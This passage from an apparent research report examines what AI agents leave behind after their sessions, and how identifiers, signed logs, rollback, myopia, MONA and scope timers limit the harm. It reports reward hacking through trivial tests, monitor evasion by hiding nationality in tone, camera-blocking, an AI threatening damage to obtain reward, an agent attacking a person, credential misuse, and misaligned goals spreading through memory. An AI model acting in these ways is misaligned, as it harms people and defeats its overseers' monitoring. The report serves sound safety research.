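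Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help reviewers decide what to look at first but cannot replace a record made at the time. That seems right, and the case is stronger for artifacts other than code, because a one-line timer or an API key contains almost nothing for a detector to analyze.

### Work with several authors

An artifact often can't be attributed to only an agent or only a human, because both have worked on it. An office manager might rewrite half of an agent's script, then ask a different agent to fix an error. Horikawa and colleagues cite one study in which 45.1 percent of accepted proposals from Claude Code were changed further, and another in which people made most of the later changes to agent-generated files.

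They also describe a dispute over an open-source media player. A contributor proposed adding 8,770 lines in changes to 95 files, with no agent label. The maintainer rejected the proposal as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had provided only autocompletion. The available evidence doesn't show who was right.

Recording the authorship of each line would settle more of these cases than labeling the whole commit. Cursor's Agent Trace, an open format from early 2026, links ranges of lines to the conversation that produced them and marks each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. But if the museum's script sends the council a wrong figure, an investigator also needs to know who asked for the report and who approved the script.

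### Identifiers and signed logs

Commit labels name a product such as Claude Code, which thousands of people may be using at once, so they don't identify the session that made a commit. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as aviation authorities register each aircraft. People dealing with that instance could look up information about it, including whom to contact if it malfunctions. Such an identifier would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who had no way to find out who was running the agent that attacked him.

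An identifier is useful as evidence only if others can't copy it or alter the records that mention it. One common protection is a chained log. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone later edits entry 12, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The harness signs the newest hash with a secret key that the agent can't reach and stores a copy of the hash on another machine. Without that copy, an intruder could delete the last few entries, and the shorter log would still look valid.

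A signed log shows that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them, but not that the entries were complete or true. If the harness never recorded what setup.py did, the log will lack that information even if its signature is valid.

An agent's identifier also doesn't show whether its actions were permitted. The museum's agent could use its own identifier correctly while doing something the manager never wanted. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, suggests that software outside the agent reauthorize it whenever its task changes materially.

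### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible demonstration project. Later that month, on February 17, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

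In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as how agents can log their actions so that nobody can tamper with the record, and how a company can tie an agent's action to the person who authorized it. They propose building on existing standards where possible. OAuth lets a user give software limited access to an account, SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts. SCIM is the most relevant to what agents leave behind, since a company could use it to remove an agent's identity from many systems at once.

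Companies broadly supported the idea. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarizes responses to a separate NIST request about agent security, lists Okta, Cloudflare and others as supporting unique, verifiable identities that an organization can revoke at machine speed. Respondents generally saw NIST's existing identity guidelines as a good foundation that doesn't yet fully cover agents. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's notice for a November 10 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

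Since then, NIST has mainly published advice. In its August post, it argues that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it published a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The demonstration project is still being planned. In November, its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments and a request for more. (The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".) In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to an official, Doug Cossa, federal agencies had no unified system for identifying their own agents.

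The planned project would cover the museum's agent better than the agents in this report's worst incidents. It focuses on agents inside an organization that controls them, and Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. An agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh, run by an anonymous person on a private machine, would be outside the project's initial scope.

### Auditing and undoing

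Once an organization knows what an agent left behind, it still has to work out how each item influenced later sessions and reverse the damage. There is little research on this. *Always-On Agents*, by Ding and colleagues, classifies 435 works by the parts of an agent's stored state they address. The works came from a search of four research databases for 2023 to 2026, plus some older foundational papers. This classification is the source of the imbalance mentioned earlier, with far more research on storing information than on undoing damage. Rollback, or undoing, is the rarest capability. Ding and colleagues say the collection covers a chosen area and is not complete, so the exact proportions matter less than the imbalance.

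The survey proposes six questions about any stored item: what allows it to influence an action, who may use it and for what, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be reversed, and what kind of thing it is, from mere evidence to a commitment that software will carry out. It also names five rules that should hold as information moves between sessions. In plain terms, they are:

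- stored information should not gain authority along the way;
- it should not spread to users or tasks it wasn't meant for;
- deleting it should also delete what derives from it;
- its origin should stay attached;
- it should be possible to trace what a rollback has to reverse.

The museum example shows why the last rule is hard to follow. Restoring Monday's backup of the computer would remove Tuesday's script and timer, but also everything the staff did on Wednesday. It would leave the key active and the promise in the officer's inbox. To undo session 0412 alone, someone would have to go through the manifest and check whether later sessions had used the script's figures. Rollback can also create new risks. For example, an attacker who could trigger it might restore a permission the manager had withdrawn.

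To make these requirements testable, Ding and colleagues built a pilot evaluation, AOEP-v0. It supplies a stream of events, takes snapshots of what the agent has stored, and scores whether the stored information changed and recovered as it should. Most memory tests check only whether an agent answers correctly. A test of this kind might have a user withdraw permission to read ticket sales, then check that no summary or scheduled job still relies on that data. The pilot illustrates which necessary fields current memory software doesn't expose. If the software doesn't show where a memory came from, an evaluator can't check whether its origin was preserved, however well the agent answers questions.

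### Privacy and cost

A complete log of tool calls could hold every email an agent read and every customer record it opened. The log is also an artifact that outlasts the session, and like the summaries and profiles in a memory store, it may keep a copy of something a customer has asked the museum to delete. Identifiers raise a separate privacy concern, because an agent that shows the same one to every website makes its user easy to track across the internet.

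An organization can reduce these risks by recording less. For the email to the council, the museum's log needs the time, the recipient and a hash of the message, but not the text. An ordinary hash doesn't protect short secrets, since anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit door codes and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Agents could also use a different identifier for each task, with only the operator able to link them, but then a website couldn't recognize an agent it had blocked the day before. Booth and colleagues ask whether identity data should be fixed or last only for a task.

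The effort involved is also a fair objection, particularly if people have to check everything. NIST warns that users who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading, and compares this to attacks that send login prompts until the victim gives in. A manifest is much quicker to review than a full log. The museum's session might involve 200 tool calls, but it left only five things, which the manager could review in a few minutes. Software can do most of the recording, and an organization can skip the review for a temporary machine with no internet access.

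Chan and colleagues similarly think identifiers are most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. By that standard, the museum's script might need only a line in the manifest, while the email to the council should carry an identifier that lets the officer find out who sent it.

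## What horizon limits still achieve when artifacts persist

An inventory helps people find artifacts after an agent has made them. Horizon limits are meant to work earlier, by making the agent indifferent to the distant future, training it only on near-term results, or ending its permission to act. Each kind of limit relies on an assumption about what can pass from one episode or session to the next, and artifacts often break that assumption.

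### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that maximizes only the reward in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, which ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

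Suppose BoMAI thinks of a way to persuade the operator to buy it a data center. The operator would have to leave the room to make the purchase, and by then BoMAI would have received all the reward it cares about, so it has no reason to try.

This works only if BoMAI believes that outside events can't change its reward. It might suspect instead that its real reward is a number in the computer's memory, which a tricked operator could arrange to alter after leaving. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favor models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to

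β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight to about 35 percent. Predicting the room alone should take less memory than predicting the room and the outside world, so BoMAI should come to treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on such harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models really do need more memory, and it guarantees nothing about early episodes. The algorithm is also far too demanding to run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which extends the work, expresses the hope that engineers could later build the same features into practical systems.

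The design allows the operator to take artifacts out of the room, as long as their effects come too late to affect BoMAI's reward. For example, the operator might ask for a program that schedules a hospital's nurses, and the hospital might use it for ten years. BoMAI would have an incentive to make the program impress the operator before the door opens, but a fault that appeared in the third month would not reduce its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell.

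The design relies on outside events not affecting an agent's results before the session ends. With internet access, they can, as happened when Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it had obtained through its malicious package. An agent that cares only about the next hour can therefore still have reasons to seek power during that hour.

### Why an indifferent agent leaves a mess

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 essay, describes a button test for myopia. Pressing the button earns the agent 1 point in the current episode but loses the agent in the next episode 10. The goal is an agent that reliably presses it, because refusing means giving up reward now for more later, as a deceptive agent might do during training.

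The button is also a good model of a careless session. An agent that passes the myopia test will leave a test server running if that saves it a minute, even if the next session then loses ten minutes working out what the server is for.

Let *b* be an artifact's benefit to the agent before the episode ends, *c* the work needed to make it, and *v* the value of its later effects. A far-sighted agent makes the artifact if *b* + *v* > *c*. An indifferent agent makes it if *b* > *c*, whether *v* is positive or negative. The table applies this to an agent moving a shop's website, with invented values in minutes of work.

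| Choice | Benefit now | Cost now | Later effect | What the indifferent agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a hidden login for later use | 0 | 10 | Lasting access for later agents | Doesn't build it |
| Create an administrator account to finish faster | 10 | 1 | A security hole | Creates it |
| Delete that account afterward | 0 | 1 | The hole closes | Leaves it open |
| Choose a key that expires tonight over a permanent one | 0 | 0 | Less exposure | Could do either |

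The first row describes a real gain in safety. An agent that doesn't value the future has no reason to hoard access, hide notes for later instances of itself, or build anything else purely for its later effects. But it has no reason to clean up either, and most of the leftover keys and processes described earlier seem to be by-products that nobody removed.

Cohen and colleagues describe a more alarming case. BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the room, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat once it had the reward. They think the danger is limited because the operator could do nothing after leaving the room. But that answer depends on the room, since an agent with tools could schedule the damage itself.

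The last two rows of the table suggest remedies. When two options are equally easy for the agent, the tool's default setting may determine which one it picks, so the default key should be the one that expires. Deleting the account takes only a minute, so any reward that outweighs a minute's work would be enough, if the agent receives it before the episode ends. The agent might then only pretend to clean up, so someone would have to check its work against an inventory that the agent doesn't control.

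Even a myopic agent might not press the button. If every session presses it, each gains 1 point and loses 10, ending with −9 instead of the 0 it would get if none did. So an agent that expects earlier sessions to have reasoned exactly as it does may not press it, even though it cares only about its own score. Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance it is already past that step expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain. The same reasoning might lead sessions to tidy up for one another, or to leave one another access that their users never approved.

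### Agents that create agents with longer horizons

The essay proposes a deliberately limited way of making decisions that would rule out such reasoning. One requirement is that an agent must never create an agent of another kind or turn itself into one. Without this rule, a myopic agent could easily produce a far-sighted one. If it has an hour to reduce the errors on a website, the quickest method may be to start a second agent with the instruction "keep errors low from now on." The second agent would keep running for years after the first received its reward within the hour.

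The rule would cover trained models and scheduled jobs that start a model, but not a fixed script or an email. It may also be hard to enforce. One commenter on the essay thinks long-term values are likely to win out when a model reasons at length.

A myopic agent could also produce lasting plans by imitating somebody who makes them. Evan Hubinger defends this approach in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). The agent's only goal is to take the action that a trusted process would take. Hubinger's example is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The imitator might reason about events years away, but only to match what HCH would do, so Hubinger thinks it would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

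Critics in the comments doubt that the far-sighted part can be separated from its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, argues that designing a tiny machine that has to work for days requires reasoning about those days, however the designer works internally. Another commenter, dxu, argues that an accurate imitation will copy any deception in the original, while one too rough to copy the deception will probably also lose the planning ability that made the original useful. evhub replies that developers should imitate only processes that wouldn't deceive them, and that non-deception is the only sense of "myopic" that matters here.

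Hubinger also accepts that a myopic agent might create non-myopic ones, but considers this problem fairly easy to solve. The proof of concept is LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent assumes its choices can't affect what other agents do. Such an agent would have no reason to write instructions for a successor. One commenter agrees that LCDT removes the incentive but expects the resulting agent to be too broken to do anything useful.

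The two sides disagree about hidden goals but would probably agree about artifacts. An agent that accurately imitates a far-sighted engineer will set up the nightly backup the engineer would have set up. So the critics are right that imitation brings back lasting plans, and Hubinger's definition of myopia never excluded such plans. Imitation can also bring back cleanup, since a careful engineer would delete the spare administrator account. What the agent leaves behind after the session therefore depends mostly on whom it imitates.

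### Training without credit from later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit what training rewards. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action at step *i* by that step's reward plus later rewards:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

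The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, but the estimate must not depend on what happens later.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. As an invented example, suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and the code written to pass them earns 0.5, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and their code earns 1.0. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards and favors the trivial tests, 1.8 to 1.4. MONA counts only the tests' own reward when it trains the test-writing step, so it favors the thorough ones, 0.9 to 0.8. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests, and code that scored well on them but badly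 on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text, which served as a kind of handoff. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, which the monitor almost never penalized. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same income left "very little disposable income." With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

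The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could get twice the reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates less accurate, a somewhat longer horizon still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

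The MONA paper also uses the incentive diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. If each step is a whole session, training gives the agent no reason to leave a trap that would earn reward in a later session. That setup would also remove the kind of credit that CompactionRL passes between context windows, so the overseer would have to judge the handoffs instead.

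The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The first model soon learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summary. The same could happen if a company graded an agent's notes by how well the next session did. Basing approval on predictions isn't completely safe either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why.

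MONA also can't prevent harm that takes only one step. A single tool call can start a job that runs forever, and the overseer has to recognize the danger before approving the call. An agent may also influence the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded to approve it, but one who doesn't is less able to judge its effects.

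On the other hand, MONA can reward cleanup. An overseer who understands why a forgotten key is dangerous can approve of deleting it without waiting for anyone to misuse it. But agents trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025. They recommended more monitoring first, and thought MONA might become necessary once undetected cheating could cause catastrophic harm.

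### What a model wants after training

Even with a horizon limit in training, a model may learn a goal that its developers didn't intend, like the agent in the red-door maze. MONA removes an incentive for multi-step cheating, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat.

A model that has learned to seek reward could want it only in the current episode or also in later ones. In a LessWrong post, Anders and Alex consider the narrower goal more likely because reinforcement learning favors it, especially in online training or training with several agents. But they think the text that models train on before reinforcement learning may give them broader goals, such as reward for every instance that shares their weights. Those goals could survive if training puts little pressure on them, or if the model behaves well to protect them.

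The difference matters if somebody other than the developer offers a reward. For example, a note in an agent's memory might promise that whoever controls its training next year will reward copies that leave a key behind today. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a post from February 2026, is about this kind of influence. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the safety organization Redwood Research, warns that models seeking things like reward or deployment may respond to remote incentives, even from people with no access to the AI project. Small rewards often satisfy such models, which helps an honest overseer who wants to reward cleanup but also helps an attacker who offers more.

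A model that cares only about its current episode should ignore a reward promised for next year. The promise could still work on a model that is unsure which episode it is in, as in the version of the button with the 10 percent threshold. Such a model might leave the key because it thinks the promised rewards may already apply. A horizon limit set in training is therefore weaker against distant incentives when the model can't tell where or when it is running.

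Motives can also change after training. Redwood Research describes how one instance of a model might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass that goal to other instances through persistent memory or shared context. This might need to happen only once. Redwood's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls such spread the most plausible near-term route to models that consistently work against their developers. Redwood therefore wants companies to look beyond tests done before deployment. Limits on training rewards would not remove a goal that a model picks up later from a memory file.

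### How far a shutdown timer reaches

A limit on permission doesn't depend on an agent's preferences, at least if software enforces it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with its user. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must ask for approval. The scope must also include a "shutdown timer", after which the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. An agent may not start sub-agents or acquire resources without explicit authorization. It must make sure that any sub-agents or third parties it delegates work to follow the same scope and stop when asked.

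These rules come from the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI updates the document continually, so the wording may have changed. In March 2026, the company still called it its formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

One of OpenAI's examples is an agent with a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. Suppose the agent also creates the five things in the table, and then the 24 hours run out.

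| Left behind | Does the scope reach it? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent comparing taxis | Yes, it must stop too | The sub-agent obeys, or software stops it |
| A daily job that starts a model to check the flight | Probably, if the job counts as a sub-agent | Deleting the job |
| A fixed script that watches hotel prices | Unclear; the script runs without the agent | Stopping the script |
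| A permanent key to the travel account | The agent must stop using it, but it still works | Revoking the key |
| An email asking the hotel for a late checkout | No, the hotel already has it | A second email, if it arrives in time |

The timer stops the agent, and the rule on delegation extends the limit to other agents. Neither clearly covers ordinary software or people. In the earlier experiment with endless scripts, a timer would have stopped the agent but not necessarily the two scripts. Wiping the machine would have stopped the scripts.

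OpenAI's rules on side effects cover part of this gap. Under them, an agent should prefer reversible actions and prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by backing up data, recording what it did and explaining how to undo it. This record would resemble the manifest discussed earlier, except that the agent would write it. The agent should also treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if it thinks it is probably in a simulation. An agent that followed this rule would avoid the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to publish its package.

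A platform could also apply the deadline to what the agent creates. OpenAI suggests recording a scope in a set format that includes a deadline. Software could copy that deadline to every job, process and key, so the price script and the travel key would stop working after 24 hours along with the agent. A user who wanted the script to continue could approve it separately. This would cut off forgotten access without relying on the agent's goals or memory, but it would also stop useful jobs that nobody remembered to renew.

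### Which limits work on which artifacts

The table shows how much each limit reduces the harm an artifact could do in later sessions, assuming the limit works as designed. The second column covers BoMAI in its sealed room, and the third covers an agent that is equally indifferent to the future but has ordinary tools. The last column covers OpenAI's rules without the added expiry dates.

| Kind of artifact | Sealed room | Indifferent agent with tools | MONA | Timer and scope |
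|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | Reduced: only what the operator takes out | Untouched if the task requires them | Reduced: no traps for later reward, but the overseer may miss flaws | Untouched |
| Memories | Untouched: BoMAI learns from every past episode | Prevented, including useful ones, unless someone rewards them now | Reduced: the overseer judges each note | Untouched |
| Skills | Reduced: only what the operator saves | Prevented, on the same terms as memories | Reduced, but a library can still select skills by results | Untouched |
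| Handoffs | Untouched: the full history carries over | Prevented at the boundary where the agent stops caring | Reduced: less reason to hide signals | Reduced: work resumes only under a new scope |
| Scheduled jobs and running processes | Prevented, unless the operator starts one | Reduced: none built only for later, but none stopped | Reduced if the overseer understands the job | Reduced: reaches sub-agents, but not clearly fixed scripts |
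| Accounts and money | Prevented, unless the operator provides them | Reduced: no hoarding, but no revoking | Reduced: the overseer can favor short-lived keys | Reduced: limits spending, but keys keep working |
| Messages | Reduced: only the operator reads them | Reduced: no long campaigns, but careless promises remain | Untouched if one approved message does the harm | Untouched once sent |
| Trained models | Prevented, unless the operator trains one | Reduced: no successor built for later aims, but one built for the task may be far-sighted | Untouched if the new model's training has no such limit | Reduced if the scope forbids training, but finished copies remain |
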